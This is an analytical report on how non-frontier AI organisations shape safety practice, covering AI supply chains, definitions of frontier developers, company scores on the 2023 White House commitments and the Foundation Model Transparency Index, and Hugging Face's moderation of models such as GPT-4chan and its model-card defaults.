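# How non-frontier organisations influence AI safety practice and norms

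## Which organisations are non-frontier, and what would count as influence?

Non-frontier organisations are the companies, non-profits and informal groups that build, adapt, host or sell artificial intelligence without training the most capable general-purpose models themselves. Most writing on AI safety concerns the few firms that do train those models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and covers how they test a model before release, what they train it to refuse and what they publish about it. Far more organisations handle a model after it leaves the firm that trained it, and many others train smaller models of their own. They write rules for their products, choose what to disclose and decide which models to offer. It is hard to establish whether any of this changes how the wider industry behaves, because two firms can arrive at the same rule independently.

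### From base model to user

An AI product usually involves several parties. It starts with a base model, a large model that a developer has trained on broad data and that others can adapt. Someone may then make a derivative model by fine-tuning the base model (training it further on narrower data), merging it with another model, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. A host stores the model and lets people download it or run it over the internet. Another company builds a product around the model, and a distributor, such as an app store or a cloud marketplace, offers the product to customers. A user then types something into it.

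*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, and the app's maker fine-tunes it on patient data from two hospitals. The contributions of these four organisations can't easily be separated, so the paper compares the result to a blended soup and a traditional product to Lego. If a summary gets a dose wrong, the fault could lie in the base model, the hospital records or the fine-tuning. The app's maker is also affected by decisions it did not make. An update to the base model can break the app, and the maker may be unable to reverse the change.

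Smaller developers work near the start of this chain. They train or fine-tune their own models below the frontier. Cohere, a Canadian company that makes language models for businesses, is an example. Deployers come later and offer a product or run a service on a model, usually another firm's. IBM is a deployer when it builds OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) includes this link among those it collects from public documents. Platform firms host, distribute, connect or handle payments for AI systems that others have made. Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading models, is one.

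Firms that alter the model they build on have more power to strengthen or weaken its safety than firms that use it unchanged. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reserves the term "downstream developer" for firms that alter the model, whether by fine-tuning it or by adding software that extends what it can do. These firms can undo earlier safety work. For example, a base model's developer may have trained it to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and later fine-tuning can override that training, sometimes unintentionally.

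Companies rarely keep to one place in the chain. IBM also trains models. Google competes with OpenAI and, according to one entry in Cen and colleagues' data, distributes OpenAI's models through its cloud. Cen and colleagues therefore describe the industry as a network, in which a firm can be upstream of a partner in one deal and downstream of it in the next. Their map includes about 9,700 organisations, both companies and public bodies, but they started their search from 36 large model providers and used mostly English sources. Coverage is densest around those providers and sparser among small deployers and repackagers, so the map is a poor guide to how many non-frontier organisations exist.

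### Where the frontier begins

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time. Every other organisation is non-frontier, whatever its size. The word "near" is imprecise, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which compares existing definitions, concludes that the field has not agreed on one. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, governments and companies defined frontier models in relative terms, as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read strictly, that definition covers only a handful of systems at any time.

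Other definitions allow a margin of about a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that leading developers founded in 2023 and fund through membership fees, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms, in either ordinary performance or high-risk capability, every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Its *Our mission* page says the definition is deliberately wider than the current state of the art so that more firms can take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, a firm that stops improving its models can lose its frontier status.

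Legislators have preferred measurable thresholds, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, puts the European Union's threshold at 10²⁵ and California's and New York's at 10²⁶, so a model can exceed the EU threshold without reaching the one in those states. California's law, SB 53, adds a test of company size. According to the National Law Review, its heaviest duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A size test is workable in a statute but misleading as a description of who does what. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that generic company-level thresholds could miss a small entity with a very capable model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, while covering huge firms in other industries that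 were only experimenting with AI.

Classing organisations by what they do avoids that mistake, though it leaves some awkward cases.

Nvidia is the easiest of them to classify. It mainly supplies AI chips, though Cen and colleagues also list it as a model provider. Selling the hardware for frontier training is different from doing the training, so Nvidia is non-frontier, however large and powerful it is, unless one of its own models comes close to the best of its day.

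Microsoft is a deployer when it puts OpenAI's models into its own software and a platform firm when it sells access to them through its Azure cloud. Only models it trained itself can make it a frontier developer, even though it is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum. When Microsoft adds a safeguard to a product running on OpenAI's model, it is shaping safety practice as a deployer, and classifying the safeguard as "frontier" would hide that.

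Whether Meta is a frontier developer depends on the year. It trains large general-purpose models and also runs social networks on which other people's AI output circulates. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety pledges from seven AI companies, including Meta and Microsoft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the examples of frontier models given in the text of the pledges: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. None came from Meta or Microsoft. The list was only illustrative, so it doesn't settle whether either company was a frontier developer, but it shows that a company can make safety pledges alongside frontier developers before its own models are named as frontier. Meta counts as a frontier developer in periods when its best model is within about a year of the leader,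 and as a smaller developer and platform firm in other periods.

The French developer Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, as did Samsung Electronics and IBM. A signature is evidence that a company was willing to accept the commitments, but we can infer little from it about how good the company's models were. Mistral is best treated as a smaller developer, though a single strong release could change that.

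Whether an organisation counts as non-frontier depends on its status when it acted. Anthropic was plainly a frontier developer by July 2023, when Claude 2 was on the White House's list. But it had existed since 2021, and anything it published on safety before it had a model near the top came from a non-frontier organisation with frontier ambitions. If we went by later status instead, the early influence of every small lab that eventually succeeded would be credited to the frontier.

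### Membership of the Forum as a stand-in

Researchers can use membership of the Frontier Model Forum to separate frontier developers from the rest. Membership is public and dated, and using it requires no judgement about capability, whereas comparing each company's best model with the leader every year is laborious and relies on benchmark results that are open to dispute. Wang and colleagues used membership to divide the 16 companies that eventually signed the White House pledges, and found that the six members did better than the ten others. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), published by the Forum, lists board members from the same six firms.

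Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is an imperfect test of whether a company is a frontier developer. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so a company could qualify by distributing models that others trained. The test probably errs more often by excluding capable developers. Members must also want to take part and promise at least three years of financial support, so a capable developer may stay out for financial or political reasons, or simply because it prefers to. xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but do not belong to the Forum, and DeepSeek has neither signed the commitments nor joined the Forum.

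Comparing the safety practices of Forum members and non-members is also difficult because the Forum admits only firms that have publicly disclosed guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models, have a review process that can delay a release, and support outside research. If a study finds that members disclose more than non-members, some of that gap comes from the entry requirements. The gap may have little to do with how capable the members' models are. To separate the effects of screening and capability, researchers would need to find non-members that would have passed the same screening.

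### Norms, and the ways influence can travel

A safety norm is a practice that organisations expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. For example, many developers publish a model card, a document that describes a model's uses, limits, training and evaluation. This practice is a norm, rather than just a common habit, if customers, researchers and rival firms demand an explanation when a developer releases a model without a card.

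Non-frontier organisations can affect such norms in several directions. Their influence is upward when a frontier developer adopts a practice or tool from a smaller organisation, or changes a safeguard because an important customer asked for it. This is probably difficult. Cen and colleagues point out that firms controlling scarce inputs such as computing power, data and model access can set the terms for those that depend on them, and most deployers depend on a few suppliers. A startup that urgently needs a particular model, for example, is poorly placed to press its supplier for changes.

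Influence among peers meets less resistance. In *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, Kaffee and Longpre (2025) use Hugging Face download records to argue that hobbyists and small groups who compress and repackage open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download) increasingly decide which models ordinary developers use. One repackaged release, they write, can matter as much to adoption as a major base model. If so, a repackager who keeps or drops the original safety documentation makes that choice for many developers. Download counts alone cannot show whether those developers read the documentation or acted on it.

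Further down the chain, a deployer sets the conditions for using a model, such as who may open an account, what the product blocks and what warning appears. Users may never learn which firm trained the model. Influence can also pass through the law, when legislators turn a voluntary practice into a duty for companies that have never heard of its originator. The companies that made the White House pledges allowed for this, saying they would keep to them until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

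### Four tests and an invented case

Saying that an organisation influenced a safety norm involves several claims, and each needs its own evidence. Adoption means that others took up the practice, compliance means that they followed it, and effect means that following it changed an outcome someone cares about, such as the number of people harmed. The last claim is that the change would not have happened without the organisation.

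The White House pledges show how much these can differ. Sixteen companies signed, so adoption is documented. To assess compliance, Wang and colleagues searched the companies' published documents for evidence on 30 indicators, but this method cannot distinguish a firm that does nothing from one that does the work without publishing evidence of it. They did not measure effects. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. A firm selling a model wants buyers to know its abilities, so perfect compliance on that point is no evidence that the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include public reports, partly to clarify what companies did differently because they had signed.

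An invented case shows what it would take to pass all four. Tern, a firm of thirty people, has a voice-cloning app that runs on another company's model. In March it publishes a rule that nobody can clone a voice until the speaker has read a consent sentence aloud, and that Tern will then wait 48 hours before switching the clone on. The following March, a frontier developer with a hundred million users announces a consent rule for its own voice tool, and Tern's founders claim credit for it.

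The announcement establishes adoption. Outside testers could check compliance by trying to clone voices without permission and counting how often they succeed. Effect is harder to measure, because a fall in fraud complaints about the frontier developer's tool might only mean that fraudsters have moved to a competitor's.

At least three other explanations could account for what looks like Tern's influence. One is a common cause. Suppose that in January, before Tern wrote its rule, criminals cloned a mayor's voice and newspapers covered it for weeks. Both companies may have been responding to that scandal. If most developers that had no contact with Tern also introduced consent rules during the same months, the scandal is the better explanation.

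A new law is another possible explanation. If a statute on voice consent took effect in February, the frontier developer may simply have obeyed it. Researchers could check whether the company follows the rule in places the statute doesn't cover, or does more than it requires. They should also read the drafting history, because legislators might have copied the consent sentence from Tern. If they did, Tern influenced the frontier developer through the law, and it would be a mistake to discard the case because a law explains it.

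The frontier developer may also have thought of the rule independently, since asking people before copying their voices is a simple idea. Internal drafts of the rule dated before Tern's announcement would nearly settle the matter, but outsiders seldom see them. The next best evidence is arbitrary details that both rules share. Nothing about consent requires a wait of exactly 48 hours, so if the larger company's rule has the same wait and similar wording, independent invention becomes hard to believe. Both firms could still have copied a third, so someone has to look for an earlier source.

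Suppose Tern survives all of this. Its influence is still only the difference between two probabilities:

P(the developer adopts the rule, given that Tern published it) − P(the developer adopts it, given that Tern did not)

If seven in ten comparable developers would have adopted a consent rule within a year of such a scandal without Tern's publication, then the publication raised the chance of adoption by at most 30 percentage points. Nobody can directly observe how likely adoption would have been without Tern. That probability has to be estimated from comparison cases, which are few for most safety practices. The developer might also have adopted the rule without Tern, but two years later. In that case, Tern's contribution is two years in which it was harder to fake a relative's voice on the telephone.

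## Do smaller firms keep their commitments and disclose more than large ones?

When a company publishes a safety principle, customers, journalists and researchers can compare its conduct with its words. If it breaks the principle, it may lose sales, staff or the goodwill of regulators. But publishing a principle constrains a company only if the principle is specific enough to check, someone checks, and breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it.

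### The joint recommendations of 2022

In June 2022 two smaller developers, Cohere and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, joined OpenAI in publishing principles for any organisation that builds or deploys large language models. *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022) recommends that providers publish and enforce usage guidelines that prohibit harmful uses such as spam and fraud, for instance by limiting how many requests a customer can send or reviewing a customer's application before it goes live. It also recommends that they evaluate models thoroughly, document known weaknesses (such as a tendency to write insecure code), publicly disclose lessons about misuse, and set high standards for the working conditions of people who review model outputs.

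The recommendations set few measurable standards, so it is much harder to check whether a provider treats every worker in its supply chain with respect than whether it has published usage guidelines. The three companies also set no deadline and appointed no one to monitor progress. VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs really means*, published the following day, called the recommendations rather abstract and pointed out that nobody could enforce them, even against the companies that signed. It also suggested that providers might be adopting such practices early because they expected the European Union to regulate them.

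The clearest sign of uptake is a set of endorsements that OpenAI printed beneath the recommendations. They came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two university research centres, one of them Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Anthropic called the practices an important step, and Microsoft welcomed them along with "other efforts". These endorsements show approval, but none of the three companies said it would follow the recommendations. Percy Liang, the Stanford centre's director, praised the effort but wanted academics, industry and civil society to help write more detailed norms.

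Even if Google or Microsoft later acted on the recommendations, it would be hard to credit Cohere and AI21 Labs, because OpenAI was a co-author and the text does not show who proposed what. The three companies also drew on their experience of selling access to models over the internet, and VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's terms of use already contained rules of this kind. Other providers with the same experience could have reached similar rules on their own.

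There is some evidence on whether OpenAI and Cohere followed their own joint advice, because Wang and colleagues later scored both companies on related points in their study of the White House pledges. For the companies' flagship models at the end of 2024, they found that Cohere, the smaller company, had published limitations and appropriate uses, but they found neither for OpenAI. OpenAI had published safety evaluations, which Cohere had not. AI21 Labs, another co-author of the advice, did not sign the pledges and has no score.

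### What sixteen companies could show

The White House pledges are a better test of whether firms keep their commitments, because more firms signed them and Wang and colleagues checked every signatory. Their 30 indicators use phrases taken directly from the eight commitments. For example, the commitment to research societal risks became four yes-or-no questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence. Press reports and leaks did not count, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

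Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three in four, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A gap of one or two points between companies means little when the scoring is this uncertain.

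The gap between the groups is far larger than that. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. Even the lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%), scored higher than IBM (53.3%), which had the highest score among the other companies. OpenAI came first with 83.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off.

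The table below averages the individual scores that Wang and colleagues published by group, with IBM shown separately. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws.

| Commitment | Indicators | Six Forum members | Ten other companies | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 67% | 17% | 0% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 83% | 35% | 50% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 44% | 10% | 0% |
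| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 81% | 54% | 86% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 75% | 43% | 50% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 50% | 27% | 67% |
| All commitments | 30 | 74% | 41% | 53% |

The members lead on every commitment, but by very different amounts. Their lead is widest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and on red-teaming, both of which require a company to run a programme. All six members showed evidence of internal red-teaming, while Nvidia was the only one of the other ten companies to do so. The lead is narrower on public reporting, which a company can do by describing its model well. IBM and Nvidia each earned six of the seven points for it, as did Google and Amazon.

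The smaller firms' public reporting, however, was weakest in the area closest to safety. Five of the six members had published safety evaluations of their models, but none of the ten other companies had. Seven of those ten had described their models' limitations, so most were willing to publish something unflattering. They may have published no safety evaluations because testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes more work than listing its known weaknesses.

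A few smaller signatories outscored large ones on particular points. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI showed evidence of red-teaming by outsiders, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, got the point for empowering trust and safety teams.

Grouping the companies by signing date gives a similar result to grouping them by Forum membership. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. But six of the July signatories are now Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average, so early signing did not go with a high score in the one case where we can separate it from Forum membership. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months mattered much, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suspect that the commitments suited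 the first group's businesses better.

At the time, the United States had no binding rules to make companies keep their commitments, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The remaining pressure was public scrutiny, and smaller firms probably attract less of it. When a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, all except Inflection replied.

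### Commitments written for model developers

Some of the low scores reflect how the commitments were written more than how the companies behaved. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best. This brought in smaller developers' models, few of which would ever have met the July test. But the commitments stayed essentially the same for companies as different as OpenAI, Adobe and Salesforce.

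One example of the problem is the commitment to secure model weights (a model's trained parameters), on which ten companies scored zero. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its owner's controls. But a company that mostly builds products on other firms' models has few weights of its own to guard, and secrecy doesn't protect a model that its developer has already released for download.

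Wang and colleagues were more generous with other commitments that did not fit a company. Anthropic does not make audio or image models, so it received by default all four points for marking such content, whereas a company could lose points on weights because that commitment did not apply to it.

The study gives the average score for model-weight security as 17% in the abstract of the published version and 22.9% in the results. The individual scores add up to 11 points out of a possible 48, which is 22.9%, so that is the figure to use. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. It earned all three points in the table of scores, and without them the average would be 16.7%. The text still has a sentence saying that no company got full marks, probably left over from before the researchers changed Palantir's score. If the newer score is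 right, the only signatory with full marks for protecting weights was a non-frontier firm.

Poorly fitting commitments help to explain why the smaller firms' scores are low, but they explain little of the gap between those firms and Forum members. Leaving out model-weight security raises the members' average to 78% and the other companies' to 44%, so the gap stays at about 34 percentage points. Leaving out red-teaming as well reduces it only to about 32. Cohere and Stability AI train models as their main business, yet neither showed evidence of internal red-teaming.

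Forum membership also earned points directly. Amazon and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with other companies because they belong to the Forum, and membership also accounted for most of the points on the indicator for taking part in a body that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, members average 73% and the others 42%, a gap of just over 30 points.

Part of the gap may also reflect how much companies write about themselves. Wang and colleagues name eight companies that published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments. These include all six Forum members but only two of the other ten companies, Inflection and Salesforce. Publishing an account did not guarantee points. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but the researchers withheld the point because Salesforce did not specify that the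 scheme covered its AI systems. Still, companies with staff to write up safety work have an advantage when only published evidence counts.

Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. The White House did some of this in 2024, when it obtained commitments on sexual images made without consent. Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different kinds of platform.

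### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Some of the smaller firms come out far ahead on another measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores developers of foundation models (the large base models that others adapt) on what they disclose. Researchers at Stanford CRFM and other universities have published three editions. Each has 100 indicators, and a developer earns one point for each it satisfies. The indicators cover how a developer built its model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release.

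| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other six |

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, with no sign of a 2026 edition by early October.

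*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave its highest scores to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. Writer and AI21 Labs both sell language models to businesses. The three lowest scorers were Mistral, the image-generation company Midjourney, and xAI, which averaged 15. The five Forum members in the sample (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle, as did the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Wan and colleagues suggest that the members want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

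Smaller firms did not, as a group, disclose much more than large ones. Averages calculated from the published figures are a little under 40 for the five Forum members and a little over 40 for the other eight companies. But the smaller firms' scores varied widely. The five companies in the sample most clearly below the frontier (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Mistral and Midjourney) took the top three places and two of the bottom three.

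The type of customer is a better guide to a company's score than its size. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies with that business model averaged about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. A likely reason is that a bank or hospital asks detailed questions before buying a model, while few people do so before trying a chatbot. But Amazon, the fourth of these companies, ranked in the middle, so having business customers is not enough to make a firm open.

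Whether a developer releases its model's weights is also a poor guide to how much else it discloses, because it can release them and still disclose almost nothing about the training data. Among developers with open-weight flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Effort also affects the scores. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers on them. The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025 and scored 13, and we do not know how the other ten would have done. The 13 are also well-known developers, which makes them a poor sample of the thousands of organisations that train or adapt models.

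The fall in the average from 58 to 41 is easy to misread because both the indicators and the sample changed in 2025. The researchers revised the indicators for the first time, making several more demanding and adding others on how developers acquire data, how people use the model and how developers monitor it after release. They also scored four companies for the first time, giving DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

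But disclosure did get worse at some companies, including AI21 Labs, one of the three most open in the index. In 2024 it disclosed how much computing power it used to train its model (6 × 10²³ operations, about one-seventeenth of the European Union's threshold) and estimates of the energy used and carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, a change that stricter indicators cannot explain.

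### Two scores for IBM

IBM scored 53.3% in the White House study and 95 out of 100 in the transparency index. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies, and the White House study based its scoring on the first edition of the index, so the gap is not explained by rival teams using different standards.

Most of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. IBM missed 14 of the 30 White House points, and eight of those were for red-teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Each of these eight points required published evidence that the company did a particular thing. A point in the index usually requires information about the model or the company. More than a third of the indicators (34) concern the resources used to build the model, including where its training data came from, what data labellers were paid and how much water training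 used. A company can disclose all of this without having done anything to make the model safer.

A company can sometimes gain credit for disclosing that it does not do something. In 2024, several developers disclosed that they had used no human labour to create training data. This information is useful, but disclosing it is different from keeping a promise to test a model before release.

The two studies agree about IBM where they overlap. IBM earned six of the seven White House points for public reporting, while OpenAI, which had the highest overall score in that study, earned five. IBM missed the point for safety evaluations, which none of the other non-members had published either.

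The index's later date and different method also helped IBM. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024 and relied on what they could find. For the 2025 index, IBM prepared its own report, knowing what the researchers wanted. IBM missed only five points in the whole index, so it must have satisfied at least 12 of the 17 indicators that cover risks, mitigations and monitoring after release. IBM may have published more about its safety work during 2025, or the report may have brought together material that the earlier search had missed.

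We should be cautious about IBM's lower White House score. IBM received the point for reporting on adversarial testing, which means attacking a model to see how it fails, but no points for internal or external red-teaming, even though somebody must have run the tests it reported. Those tests may not have met the researchers' criteria for red-teaming, but a slightly different reading of the wording could have raised IBM's score by a point or two. IBM would still have scored well below Amazon and Meta.

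A buyer choosing between IBM and a Forum member could therefore learn much more about how IBM built its model, but would find more published evidence that the Forum member had tested its model for dangerous capabilities. The buyer could not tell from either score which model causes less harm in use.

### Whether larger firms followed

Between 2024 and 2025, IBM and Writer raised their scores significantly, while scores at Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by two to six points, at OpenAI by 14 and at Meta by 29. These falls moved the larger firms further from the most open small firms, so the small firms do not appear to have been setting a norm. The new indicators probably explain some of the falls, but IBM and Writer rose under the same indicators, which suggests that the others could have done better had they wanted to.

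So far, IBM's six unique disclosures show only what one company was willing to say. They would be a good test of IBM's influence in a later edition. If several Forum members began publishing the same items and describing them similarly, IBM would have some claim to have led them.

The large firms resemble one another more closely. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon and Google disclosed similar items, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. With two exceptions, Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, and more. These companies may be watching one another, or they may face the same customers, lawyers and journalists. The pattern does not support the idea that they follow firms like Writer.

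The index itself, which is produced by a university research group and so also comes from a non-frontier organisation, had a clearer influence. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies that did so revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. Because the reports were written for the index, much of this information would probably not have come out that year without it. This is better evidence of influence than there is for most voluntary schemes.

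The smaller developers responded most to the Stanford ranking. New disclosures made up about half of the points that AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha received in 2024. AI21 Labs gained 50 points between the first two editions, while OpenAI gained one. A small firm that sells to businesses may value a high place in the ranking because few potential customers have heard of it, whereas OpenAI did not need the publicity.

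Stanford CRFM records that 74% of the companies it contacted for the 2024 edition of the index agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did so for 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both took part in 2024 but left the researchers to compile their 2025 reports. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the largest drop of any company. The index could increase disclosure only while companies were willing to cooperate.

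Legislation could make the change more durable. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and to the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. This is their own account, and only the drafting history could show how much of the European text came from the index. If they are right, the index will keep affecting companies that no longer answer its questions. A developer that sells in Europe cannot drop a legally required disclosure as easily as AI21 Labs dropped its voluntary energy figures in 2025.

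## How does a model-hosting site shape what developers document and publish?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores about a dozen well-known developers. Hugging Face hosts models from a much larger and more obscure group of people and firms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on the site. Each has its own page, where visitors can download the files and read the developer's description. Hugging Face decides which models may stay and designs the page that developers fill in.

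### Deciding which models may stay

In the summer of 2022, Hugging Face had to decide what to do about a model called GPT-4chan, and it had no content policy that covered the case. The model was made by Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel. He took GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He let the chatbot post on the board more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in a browser. When a graduate student gave it harmless tweets to continue, it produced a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

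*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that three days after Kilcher uploaded the model, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment. He said the model could stay if Kilcher added clearer warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff later blocked access completely, explaining that they had found no licence or access restriction that would limit the model to research. One user objected that a model is only a tool.

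Gorwa and Veale argue that models are hard to moderate because they are tools and can also contain content. A language model memorises some of its training text (GPT-J memorised at least 1%) and may repeat a passage when someone types the words that come before it. It can also produce text that was not in its training data, such as a biography pieced together from scattered facts. A site may therefore host private or illegal material that its staff cannot see by looking at the files.

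A model can serve purposes that its developer never considered. GPT-4chan, for example, might help researchers build a hate speech detector, or help someone harass people on a large scale. A moderator could judge such a model by its stated purpose, by what people have done with it, or by what it might be used for. Reading the stated purpose takes little time. The other two approaches require a site to track how people use the model elsewhere or predict how they will, and few hosting companies have the staff for that.

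After GPT-4chan, Hugging Face wrote more detailed rules. Its May 2021 terms did little more than ban misleading or unlawful content and let the company remove anything it found concerning. A policy of August 2022 set rules for users' comments, but for models and datasets it only invited public discussion. In June 2023 the company extended a single list of restricted content to everything on the site. The list includes malicious code, harassment and sexual content made without consent. Some entries depend on what a developer intended and others on what happened afterwards, so moderators still have a lot of discretion.

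That discretion matters most when a case is political. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that could apparently produce audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited religious and political activities. The company at first redacted its public record of the takedown request, but after press reports it said the request came from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure. An unusual clause written by developers of voice software thus became grounds for removing what many countries would protect as satire. In 2021 the Chinese authorities had asked GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice, and GitHub apparently declined to remove them worldwide.

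GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, had already faced many of these problems with ordinary software. In October 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after lawyers advised that youtube-dl did not break any copy protection, then set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints. Few smaller sites could afford such a thorough review of a complaint.

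In 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email server, which hacking groups were already attacking. Many security researchers protested, because they routinely publish such code after a fix is available to help defenders test their systems. GitHub's draft policy would have banned tools that support ongoing attacks, but after consulting its users it adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in an attack. This is unusually good evidence of outsiders changing a platform's rule, because the draft, the objections and the final text are all public.

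Deleting a model or program from a hosting site makes it harder to find, but anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it again. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it after an outcry, and GitHub deleted copies that other people had uploaded. Gorwa and Veale still found copies on GitHub in the autumn of 2023.

### Access gates and automated checks

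Platforms often prefer to make a risky model less convenient to use. Hugging Face can disable a model's browser demo or make the model less visible. It also lets developers gate a model, requiring users to accept its terms and share their contact details before downloading it. When Meta released Llama 2, Hugging Face gave access only to people whose email addresses were on a list supplied by Meta.

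A gate requires users to agree to the terms explicitly, which makes it harder for them to claim that they never saw the terms. But Hugging Face did not verify users' contact details in the period that Gorwa and Veale studied, and they suggest that such gates might be little more than "friction theatre". A gate also has no effect on what people do after downloading the model.

Automated scanning has a different weakness in that it can look for malicious code in a file but cannot easily detect what a model has memorised or predict how people will use it. The file list of Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool*, for example, shows the word "Safe" beside individual files, with no explanation there of what the check covered. In 2023 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, used Amazon's image-recognition service to flag uploaded pictures, but this also did not examine the models themselves.

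### Why a default can spread faster than a principle

Hugging Face's public list of takedown requests had ten entries in November 2023, when the site hosted more than 300,000 models. Few developers will deal with its moderators, but anyone who uploads a model through the website sees the form.

Hugging Face influenced the norm of writing model cards mainly by spreading it. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, while she was at Google, a much larger company, and she later moved to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) introduced an updated template, an annotated version explaining how to complete each section, and a tool for writing a card without programming.

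According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site displays a model's README file as its model card. Programmers have long included a README with their software to explain what it does, so many developers produce a model card just by following this habit. The file begins with metadata, which are short labelled entries for details such as the model's language, licence, task and training datasets. The site uses these entries to filter search results, display the licence and link to the datasets. Developers who create the file on the website see a form with the recommended fields.

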